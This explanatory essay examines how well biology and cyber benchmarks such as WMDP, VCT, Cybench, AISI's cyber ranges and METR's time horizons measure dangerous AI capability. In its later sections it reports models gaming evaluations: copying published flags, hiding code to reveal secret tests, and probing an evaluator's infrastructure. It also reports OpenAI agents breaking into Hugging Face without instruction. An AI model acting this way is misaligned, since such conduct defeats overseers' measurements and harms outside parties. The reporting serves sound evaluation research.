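A test-taker who doesn't know the answer might pick the longest option, because question writers tend to take more care over the correct one. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) contains some evidence that models may do the same on WMDP's computer security questions. The researchers made a small model forget hacking knowledge, then attacked it to bring the knowledge back. The correct option was the longest on 52 per cent of the 21 questions where the attack raised the model's accuracy, and on 14 per cent of the other seven. One question asked what a setting called "max_len" does in a software-testing program, and the correct answer, that it sets a maximum length,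 could be guessed from the name. These results cover 28 questions, none from biology, so they are only a hint of what may be happening in the biology section.

A model can also pick the right option without seeing the question by knowing the subject, rather than by using a trick. For example, the correct option might be "Plants release oxygen during photosynthesis" and the other three might be false statements about plants. Anyone who knows a little botany could choose correctly without seeing the question.

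*Deep Ignorance* also compares two models of the same size, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove documents about hazardous biology. On the 405 questions that the three larger models had answered from the options alone, the ordinary model scored 73.33 per cent and the filtered one 49.14 per cent. Removing those documents should have made little difference if the questions tested only skill at taking tests, so some of the apparent shortcuts must rely on knowledge of biology.

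On the other 868 questions, the ordinary model scored 43.20 per cent and the filtered one 34.68 per cent. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 24 and 13 per cent. This is good evidence that WMDP measures biological knowledge to some extent, since filtering out the knowledge lowered the score. But the results are also a reason to distrust the headline figures, because if a model could get half the answers from the options alone, only 31.6 points of a score of 81.6 per cent would come from questions it needed to read.

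Public tests can also leak into training data, and a model that has memorised the answer key may be unable to produce a fact for a user who phrases the question differently. Li and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that they drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training. They suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends. A model that has learned a fact from the original paper does possess that fact, though, even if it can't reason with it.

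Other irrelevant factors lower scores, which is more worrying in a safety test. When Beam's developer ran SecureBio's tests, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and the marking program treated those answers as missing until the testers corrected for it. The developer also counted refusals as wrong answers on VCT. A model that knows the answer but declines to give it would then score the same as one that doesn't know, even though a user who found a way around the refusal could still get the answer.

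### What the tests leave out

Someone making a biological weapon would have to obtain the starting material, keep it alive, produce enough of it and deliver it. Written questions can cover what a person needs to know at each of these stages, but the three public tests cover them unevenly. In WMDP, 152 of the 1,520 biology questions fall into a category called "expanding access", which includes knowledge about obtaining pathogens. Li and colleagues deliberately left the release of pandemic agents out of WMDP, except where it appears in questions on the history of biological weapons. VCT concentrates on laboratory work, and LAB-Bench was not designed to measure dangerous capabilities.

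Private tests can fill some of these gaps. For Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy, experts listed the laboratory work involved in acquiring, producing, scaling up, storing and transporting biological agents. They then wrote questions about less harmful organisms with similar properties. The questions cover more of the subject, but the model still only has to choose answers. No set of questions can show whether the person using the model has the equipment or could carry out the work.

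For this reason, Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study the whole path to a weapon. Ho and Berg report a similar objection from virologists, that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting notice. They also give the reply that many people already have access to such laboratories. The objection therefore counts strongly against the fear that lone amateurs might make a weapon at home, but much less against the fear that a trained biologist might make one at work.

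Li and colleagues anticipated the complaint that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck, and they give three reasons for testing knowledge anyway:

- Laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur biology may make materials and equipment easier to get.
- Some knowledge helps people get around the other bottlenecks, for example by showing them weaknesses in the checks that suppliers carry out.
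- Knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected damage even if the chance of success stays low.

The point about automation is a forecast, which a knowledge benchmark can't confirm. The argument about expected damage is sound as long as the attacker has some chance of completing every other stage.

The claim that knowledge can remove other bottlenecks is the most persuasive of the three, because it describes how a model's answer could change what happens in a laboratory. But it applies only to some questions, so a developer relying on it would need to report the score on those questions separately.

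### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Critics of written tests often point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. SecureBio designed VCT to test some of it. Ho and Berg therefore consider VCT substantially more informative than WMDP, where many questions remind them of a science quiz. They also rate it above LAB-Bench. They note that LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA questions rely on artificial errors in published procedures, and that a real attacker could read the correct version.

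Sceptics reply that the most important knowledge is hands-on skill. Ho and Berg call this somatic tacit knowledge and agree that multiple-choice questions generally don't test it. They quote Norwood (2025), who accepts that AI could help with design but argues that repeated physical testing is unavoidable.

The two sides partly mean different things by "tacit". If a skill can't be put into words, nobody can write a question about it with an answer key. VCT must therefore test things that virologists have learned from experience and rarely publish but can explain when asked. For example, an experienced colleague or a language model can tell a student who is learning to grow animal cells in a dish that the cells will come loose if she rinses them too roughly. But she will probably learn how rough is too rough by losing a few dishes of cells.

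Ho and Berg think that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill. They say that expert virologists regard it as important but don't rank it far above the other obstacles. They also argue that high scores on tests like VCT should matter to anyone who thought unpublished know-how in general would hold amateurs back. This seems right. Before models passed these tests, it was reasonable to believe that such know-how was available only from experienced colleagues, and that belief is now hard to maintain. But the scores don't give sceptics a reason to change their minds if their argument was always about manual skill.

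The disagreement is about why beginners fail. A model that does well on VCT could help them a great deal if they mostly fail because they don't know what to change after a bad result, but it will help much less if they know what to do and can't do it properly. A written test can't show which is true because nobody attempts the experiment. Finding out requires a laboratory trial with novices, such as the one researchers ran in 2025.

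The sceptics' case could weaken even if people's manual skills don't improve, because machines or contract laboratories could do the delicate work. Li and colleagues mention the trends towards both. How much these trends help an attacker depends on factors outside the model, namely which steps a machine can do and whether the companies offering such services check what customers order.

### Saturation and the questions that still separate models

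Ho and Berg plotted models' scores on biology benchmarks over time. In early 2023, most scores were below those of human experts. By mid-2025, models clearly outscored the experts on most benchmarks and were approaching full marks. A high average can hide further progress, because the questions that models have only recently begun to answer correctly may be a small part of the test.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by looking at individual questions. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) explains how to apply it to AI. The method treats a model's ability as a hidden quantity and estimates it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It also estimates the difficulty of each question, on the same scale as ability, and its discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises as ability passes the difficulty level. For multiple-choice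 questions, one can add a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing. The formula is:

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *P* is the chance of a right answer, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is its discrimination and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options.

Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and every question has a discrimination of 2. On an easy question (difficulty 1), the weaker model has a 98.7 per cent chance of being right and the stronger one 99.8 per cent. On a hard question (difficulty 3.5), the chances are 45 and 80 per cent. On a test with 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, the models' scores would differ by less than five percentage points, even though the stronger model would get about 35 more of the hard questions right.

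Testers need a rule for deciding when a question is no longer useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated if the three most capable models from the previous six months all answer it correctly.

In August 2026, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an item response analysis of biology benchmarks. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information, but that a group of harder ones still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. These findings are a good reason to keep the hard questions and report their results separately instead of abandoning the benchmarks. They also suggest that models may still be improving at biology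 even though their average scores have levelled off.

The analysis can't show that the hard questions measure danger. The formula uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers, so questions about beetle classification could separate strong models from weak ones just as well. Experts link the difficult tasks to real-world risk by judging what an attacker would need. That judgement may well be correct, but it needs separate evidence.

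One benchmark can also measure several abilities at once. Ai2, an American AI research institute, built BenchMIRT, a tool based on item response theory, to separate them. WildJailbreak, for example, tests whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Ai2 found that refusing the harmful requests was more closely associated with safety, and answering the harmless ones with general reasoning. A biology benchmark might similarly measure both specialised knowledge and general reasoning, so a rising score could reflect improvement in either.

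### Which inferences the scores support

A high score is real evidence of what a model knows. VCT provides better evidence than WMDP because blind guessing on it earns almost nothing and its answers are hard to look up. It is less certain that the model can use that knowledge in longer work. Beam came first of the 13 models on SecureBio's human pathogen test and tied for third on VCT, but came only eleventh on a task in which models used software to design DNA fragments. That task covered ten sequences, and Beam solved all ten at least once in three attempts, so its lower rank may reflect inconsistency more than inability.

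The tests partly support the inference that a model with that capability can help a person. The virologists who averaged 22.1 per cent on VCT had internet access, so a model that scores far higher can supply answers that even trained people struggle to find. This is useful evidence about how models compare with existing sources. But whoever writes a VCT question has already noticed what matters, described the failed experiment clearly and listed the possible explanations. A novice would have to do most of this alone.

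The scores provide almost no evidence that a model's help would lead to a completed weapon, and none about expected harm. Drawing either conclusion from a VCT score requires separate evidence about materials, manual skill and the number of people who would try. Ho and Berg similarly don't regard existing evaluations as strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they think Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections because it couldn't rule out the possibility.

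Low scores are sometimes more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, while a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg likewise treat low scores as a good sign and high ones as ambiguous. The argument is reasonable if the testers have dealt with refusals and formatting errors, and if the model can't look up what it doesn't know. Meta's LitQA2 results show how much search can matter. Few developers of leading models can still use WMDP this way, however. Li and colleagues proposed that a score above some threshold could trigger a more thorough evaluation, but GPT-4 had already reached 81.6 per cent when they published the benchmark.

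## Do capture-the-flag tasks show whether a model can attack real systems?

A virology quiz can only show that a model recognises good advice, whereas in a cyber test the model can attack the testers' own computers. It is uncertain how closely those computers resemble the ones a criminal or spy would target.

### How the tasks work

In one capture-the-flag task, an agent (a model that can run commands and read the results) has to get past a login page that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The agent receives a copy of the page's files. One file reveals the username and password, and another contains a programming mistake that lets a visitor bypass the one-time code. An agent that finds both can log in and read the flag.

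Capture-the-flag tasks are easy to grade because a program checks whether the submitted text matches the flag and awards 1 or 0. Nobody has to judge how good the attack was, and blind guessing has almost no chance of success. A written plan for a laboratory procedure is much harder to grade, because two experts may disagree about whether it would work.

The login task comes from *Cybench*, for which Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 tasks from four professional-level hacking competitions. The tasks fall into six categories, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). The researchers chose competitions from 2022 to 2024 so that models were less likely to have seen the solutions in training, and they wrote a solution script for every task to confirm that it was solvable.

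Because many tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, Zhang and colleagues broke each task into smaller questions that earn partial credit. GPT-4o answered four of the five questions on the login task correctly, including the last, which asked for the flag. Its one mistake was naming the wrong file as the source of the bypass. The next question named the right file, so the smaller questions can give away part of the solution.

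Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed in the original competition. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without the smaller questions as guidance, none of the eight models they tested solved a task that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. This is good evidence that tasks that were hard for people were also hard for those models.

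However, a first solve time is the fastest team's time, so it depends on how many teams entered. If each team has a 10 per cent chance of solving a puzzle within an hour, the chance that at least one does so is 65 per cent with ten teams and over 99 per cent with fifty. The same puzzle would probably look harder in a small competition.

A worse problem with newer competitions is that their solve times may no longer measure human effort. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that teams using AI now solve some intermediate puzzles faster than any human plausibly could. Benchmark designers therefore have to choose between new puzzles, whose solve times may be unreliable, and old ones, which may be in a model's training data. Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that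 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, so designers do need new puzzles.

### What the puzzles leave out

Zhang and colleagues argue that carefully chosen puzzles can be effective proxies for real hacking. They acknowledge, however, that each puzzle usually tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack may chain several weaknesses.

A real attacker first has to choose a target and find a way to reach it. A capture-the-flag task supplies the target and guarantees that it has a weakness, so an agent has reason to keep looking even after three hours of failure. Real software may have no weaknesses left to find. Epoch AI reports that when Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited code library, it found one low-severity weakness and raised four false alarms.

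Finding the flag also confirms that an agent's attack has worked. People who search real code have to sort true findings from false ones. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine public bodies used AI models to scan their own published code. They reported 407 findings for £13,000 in model usage, but the agents produced possible findings far faster than people could check them. Some of the weaknesses were already known and covered by other protections.

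Most capture-the-flag tasks have no defenders, so a score does not measure whether the agent could avoid detection. An agent can try thousands of passwords on a puzzle server without consequence, but doing so on a company's network might lead someone to disconnect the machine. The task also ends when the agent reads the flag, while a criminal who has broken in still has to find something valuable, then steal it or disrupt the victim's work before anyone intervenes.

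These omissions mostly make a puzzle score overstate the danger, but some make the score understate it. Many real organisations run old, unpatched software and have employees whom an attacker can deceive. A badly run small business may be easier to break into than a professional-level puzzle is to solve. A model that fails the puzzles could still help someone attack such a business, so a low score is a poor basis for ruling out danger.

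### Puzzle code and real code

Researchers can test how much messy code matters by keeping the type of attack the same and changing the code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to doing this with attacks on image-recognition programs. These attacks alter a picture slightly so that the program misidentifies it, and researchers have published many defences against them. In the benchmark, an agent must read about a defence, study its code and produce pictures that defeat it.

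Some of the defences are exercises from a self-study course, for which published methods were rewritten to be as simple as possible to analyse. The others are real defences, which use the code that researchers released with their papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 per cent of the exercises but only 13 per cent of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 broke 79 and 30 per cent, and the strongest combination of agents broke 87 and 37 per cent.

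The two Claude models scored about the same on the exercises. The benchmark's first version had 24 exercises, so a gap of four percentage points is about one exercise, yet Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. In that first version, Carlini and colleagues also reported that another model did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the real defences (21 per cent) but worse on the exercises (54 per cent), so exercise scores alone would have misidentified the more dangerous of those two models.

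Carlini and colleagues caution against applying this too broadly. Research code is often messier than commercial code but also much shorter, and attacks on image classifiers are unlike most hacking. The real defences may also be harder to break for reasons unrelated to untidy code.

Real software is still difficult for newer models. *ExploitGym* gives an agent an input that triggers a known weakness in a real program, such as the core of the Linux operating system, and asks it to develop a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 weaknesses, or 17 per cent. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's developers estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the weaknesses allow the required attack. If the share is 65 per cent, the model exploited about 27 per cent of those it could have. The same model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).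 The two sets of tasks differ in more than realism, so the gap only suggests that realism makes the tasks harder.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, uses real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models:

| Labelled difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
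| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra's large gains show that poor results on real targets can quickly become outdated. The difficulty labels are also a poor guide to how well the models perform. Sol did slightly better on "hard" challenges than on "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium".

### How agents obtain the flag

A correct flag shows that the agent got the right text, but it doesn't show how. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the recorded actions of six leading models on 240 challenges from Cybench and three other benchmarks. Two AI judges labelled each step and looked for an attack on the target before the flag first appeared. Security researchers then checked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5 per cent of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and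 86.7 per cent of the verdicts that none had.

The models recovered 1,056 flags, which Milner and colleagues sorted into three groups:

- In 72.9 per cent of cases, the agent had carried out an attack that produced the flag.
- In 10.9 per cent, it had worked out the flag by reasoning that human reviewers confirmed, without a visible attack.
- In 16.2 per cent, nothing in the record supported the flag.

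The cases of confirmed reasoning deserve some credit, because deducing a hidden message from a program's code can take real skill. The unsupported cases are harder to credit. In 151 of them, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it, and 17 involved a memorised answer or an outside source. In one Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from it.

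Milner and colleagues also rated the depth of each run on a five-point scale: preparation (1), gathering information (2), analysing weaknesses (3), exploiting them (4) and acting after the break-in (5). Genuine solutions reached an average depth of 4.3, and shortcuts 2.8. Exploitation appeared in 89 per cent of genuine solutions and 42 per cent of shortcuts. This difference is partly a matter of definition, since a solution counted as genuine only if it contained an attack. Under 2 per cent of all the agents' steps came after a break-in, which confirms that these tasks test little of what an intruder does next.

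On Cybench, 31 per cent of the recovered flags were not backed by an attack, against 8.6 per cent on the benchmark with the lowest share. Excluding these flags lowered every model's score by 17 to 23 per cent and changed the models' ranking. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model, so a developer can't correct every cyber score by the same percentage.

Real intruders also take shortcuts, so reading a password someone left exposed is a valid way to break in if a real organisation might be that careless. But a flag that is visible because of how the testers packaged the puzzle, or because the solution is on the internet, has no equivalent in a hospital's network.

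Other shortcuts may reveal more about danger than the intended solution would. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of AISI's test runs without being prompted to. Some searched for answers online, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. When a set-up error made a task impossible, one model tried to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. AISI says the attempt might have worked on a less secure system. A flag obtained by breaking the rules doesn't measure the intended skill, but an unauthorised attempt to get into a live system is closer to a real attack than the puzzle was.

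### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines in which an agent has to link many actions into one attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including stealing login details and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

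A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In late 2026 AISI published results from a third, "Zero Energy", which has much stronger protections and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The table shows how many attempts succeeded from start to finish:

| Range | Published | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
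| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

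Complete solutions are a strict standard, so AISI also counts the steps a model completes. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The step count can help explain a failure. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* points out that Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure there is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

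The rise from three to six solutions of The Last Ones is only weak evidence of improvement. If the true chance of success were 45 per cent in both rounds, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more solutions about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

Cyber ranges test planning and persistence, which isolated puzzles mostly don't. But according to AISI, the ranges The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes them as small, undefended networks that the attacker can already access. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

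Some evidence suggested that defences would matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents in networks with some defences. It found that the agents could alter their attacks to get past protections on individual machines, but they also left warning signs, overlooked hidden ways in, and performed very differently from one run to the next.

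AISI built Zero Energy to be a harder target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, at a median cost of $168. This result is much better evidence about attacks on real networks than a puzzle score, because the models had to find a route the designers hadn't built in.

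Several conditions still favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which would need a trial with people. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

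The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders in the test should therefore give little reassurance to an organisation that has none of its own.

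### What real intrusions add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The research organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The Decoder describes it as an attempt to get a benchmark's solution, while METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Whatever the motive, the break-in shows that at least some of the ability that cyber tests measure carries over to real targets.

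Earlier results had made it reasonable to expect that leading models would break into some real networks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company first treated a model as having "High" cyber capability in February, and AISI published its range results in April and May. But AISI had declined to predict what would happen against well-defended systems, and none of the scores gave a probability that could be checked against later events.

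The intrusion is also weak evidence about how often one agent succeeds, which is what most benchmarks measure. Hundreds of tries can produce a success even if each one is very unlikely to work, as with the attack method that was given 392 attempts at each request. To check whether scores predict success, researchers would also need data on failed attacks.

Capability scores could not have predicted that the agents would attack a company without being told to. In AISI's ranges, testers instruct the model to break in, so the result shows what it can do when asked. The rule-breaking rates are more relevant to what happened at Hugging Face, but The Decoder reported them only after the companies had disclosed the intrusion. In August AISI described an incident in its own cyber-range testing and called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

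Attacks that people direct are closer to the misuse that these tests are meant to assess, but less is known about the AI's part in them. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Capture-the-flag puzzles don't test for this kind of disruption. To compare the incident with a benchmark score, we would need to know which model the attackers used and how much of the work it did.

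Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a weakness, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It also counted the serious weaknesses that 21 organisations recorded in their software. The totals were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May, soon after some of these organisations gained access to the model.

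Funding may partly explain this apparently successful prediction. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same budget. Epoch AI therefore considers it well established that the model is better at exploiting weaknesses, but uncertain whether it is better at finding them. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the funding would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget.

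## Do short agentic tasks show what an agent can do in a long operation?

AISI's cyber ranges let an agent attempt a whole attack, but one of them took five months to build, and nobody can safely build the equivalent for a biological weapon. Testers therefore rely on short tasks that each stand for one piece of a longer operation. An agent might write code for a laboratory robot in one task and design a protein in another. Someone then has to judge from the results of these tasks what the agent could do in a full operation.

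Multiplying an agent's success rates on short tasks is the natural way to estimate its chance of completing a long operation, but it can give the wrong answer. The chance of completing a three-step operation is the chance of completing the first step, times the chance of completing the second once the first has worked, times the chance of completing the third once the first two have. A short task instead measures how often an agent completes a step from a clean starting point that the testers supply. In a real operation, the agent starts the second step from whatever it produced in the first, which may contain an unnoticed mistake. It also has to work out what the second step is, which the testers have already decided in a short task.

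### Seven steps in a row

If an operation has seven independent steps and each works half the time, all seven succeed only about 0.8 per cent of the time (0.5⁷). Olvera multiplies probabilities in this way in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* to argue that an unskilled attacker has almost no chance of success, even with AI.

If a model raises the chance of success at every step to 70 per cent, all seven steps succeed 0.7⁷ = 8.2 per cent of the time. The attacker still fails more than nine times in ten, so Olvera is right that success remains unlikely. But success is about ten times as likely as before, so expected harm would rise about tenfold if nothing else changed.

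Olvera could reply that models don't help with every step. Olvera says that AI helps substantially with sourcing, and that the remaining steps are physical, manual and specific to the organism. If the model raises the success rate of only one step to 70 per cent, the overall success rate goes from 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. As with the five-stage weapon earlier, the result depends mostly on how many steps the model improves.

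Long chains also magnify small errors in the scores. AISI's simulated company network has 32 steps. If each step's outcome were independent, an agent with a 95 per cent chance of completing each step would finish all 32 in 19 per cent of attempts, while one with a 98 per cent chance would finish in 52 per cent. A tester who ran one step 20 times would have trouble telling these agents apart, because the weaker one would succeed every time in 36 per cent of such tests and the stronger one in 67 per cent.

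### When the steps aren't independent

An agent that notices a failure can try again. If each try at a step has a 50 per cent chance of success, an agent with two tries per step completes a given step 75 per cent of the time and all seven steps 13 per cent of the time. With three tries per step, it completes all seven 39 per cent of the time.

Retrying is harder in a laboratory than in hacking. Olvera points out that checking biological material takes hands-on work and risks contaminating it, but that people who skip the check may discover a failure three steps later. Materials can also spoil during a delay. An attacker who learns of a failure only at the end has to repeat the whole chain to try again. If each complete attempt has a 0.8 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts have only a 54 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

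A second try is also useless if it repeats the same mistake. A researcher on a laboratory trial with novices told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A novice who asks the model to check its own answer may get the same error back, then carry it into steps that would otherwise have gone well.

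Shared causes can also make success in the whole operation more likely than multiplying the success rates of its steps would imply. Suppose half of all attackers complete each of seven steps 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time. The skilled half complete all seven steps 48 per cent of the time and the other half almost never, so the overall success rate is 24 per cent. A tester who pooled their results would see 50 per cent at every step and calculate an overall rate of 0.8 per cent, about a thirtieth of the true figure. The same thing happens if an agent attacks a mixture of neglected and well-protected networks.

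Human help can let an agent complete an operation it could not finish alone. Suppose an agent completes each of six steps 90 per cent of the time but always fails the seventh. If a helper can do the seventh step 80 per cent of the time, the chance of finishing rises from zero to 43 per cent. This division of labour is realistic. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), describing its scientists' own sessions with that OpenAI model, states that the model meaningfully helped experts with dual-use work (research with both beneficial and harmful applications), but that human input was still necessary because the model's judgement and perspective were limited.

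Such help weakens the argument, also made by the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2024, that a low score is reassuring even if a high one is ambiguous. An agent's failure on a test of one step is reassuring only if the attacker needs that step and can't get it done any other way. The blog's preferred test avoids this problem by covering the whole process. It would give non-experts $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half of them would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet.

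### METR's time horizon

METR instead measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and summarises the result as a time horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculated this for GPT-5.6 by giving it over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and recording how consistently it finished each one.

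The calculation fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon and *β* is how steeply *P* falls each time *t* doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 50 per cent. The formula resembles the item response formula used for biology questions, but uses human completion time in place of difficulty and has no term for guessing.

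An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that would take a person eight hours, so it isn't dependable on tasks of that length. The figure also doesn't mean that the agent can work for eight hours without stopping. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that it is an estimate of human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner. If an agent succeeded on 90 per cent of one-hour tasks and 50 per cent of eight-hour tasks, its success curve would pass through 80 per cent at just over two hours.

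Extending the same agent's curve beyond the tested tasks is risky, because two curves that fit the short tasks can give very different predictions for long ones. METR's formula gives a success rate of 15 per cent at 40 hours, or a week's work. Another model could treat each task as a series of identical, independent hours, with a 50 per cent chance of getting through eight of them. That model gives 92 per cent at one hour, close to the observed 90, but only 3 per cent at 40 hours.

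Evaluators use these estimates to judge risk. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR used a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes to support its conclusion that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, at least for automating AI research or copying itself and escaping control. The uncertainty ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, which METR could tolerate because even the top of the range was under six hours. The tasks are also software work, so a six-hour horizon would not mean that the model could do six hours of a virologist's job.

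### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

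METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, even though every row uses the same model and the same recorded attempts. The upper limit for the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

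The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57 per cent if the tester discards those attempts and 70 per cent if the tester counts them as successes. The horizon is shorter than a day under the first rule and longer under the other two. The suite can't show how much longer, because its longest tasks take a person about a day, according to Transformer. Long tasks are also scarce, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative ones.

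Each rule depends on a different assumption about what Sol would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol would have failed all of those tasks, which is too harsh if it cheated because cheating was quicker. Counting it as success assumes that Sol would have passed them all. Discarding the attempts assumes that the tasks Sol cheated on were no harder for it than others of the same length, which is doubtful because a model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck.

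Fixing the exploited bugs and rerunning the affected tasks would show whether Sol could do them without cheating. More computing time on the same tasks won't resolve that question. However, METR notes that the wording of instructions and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

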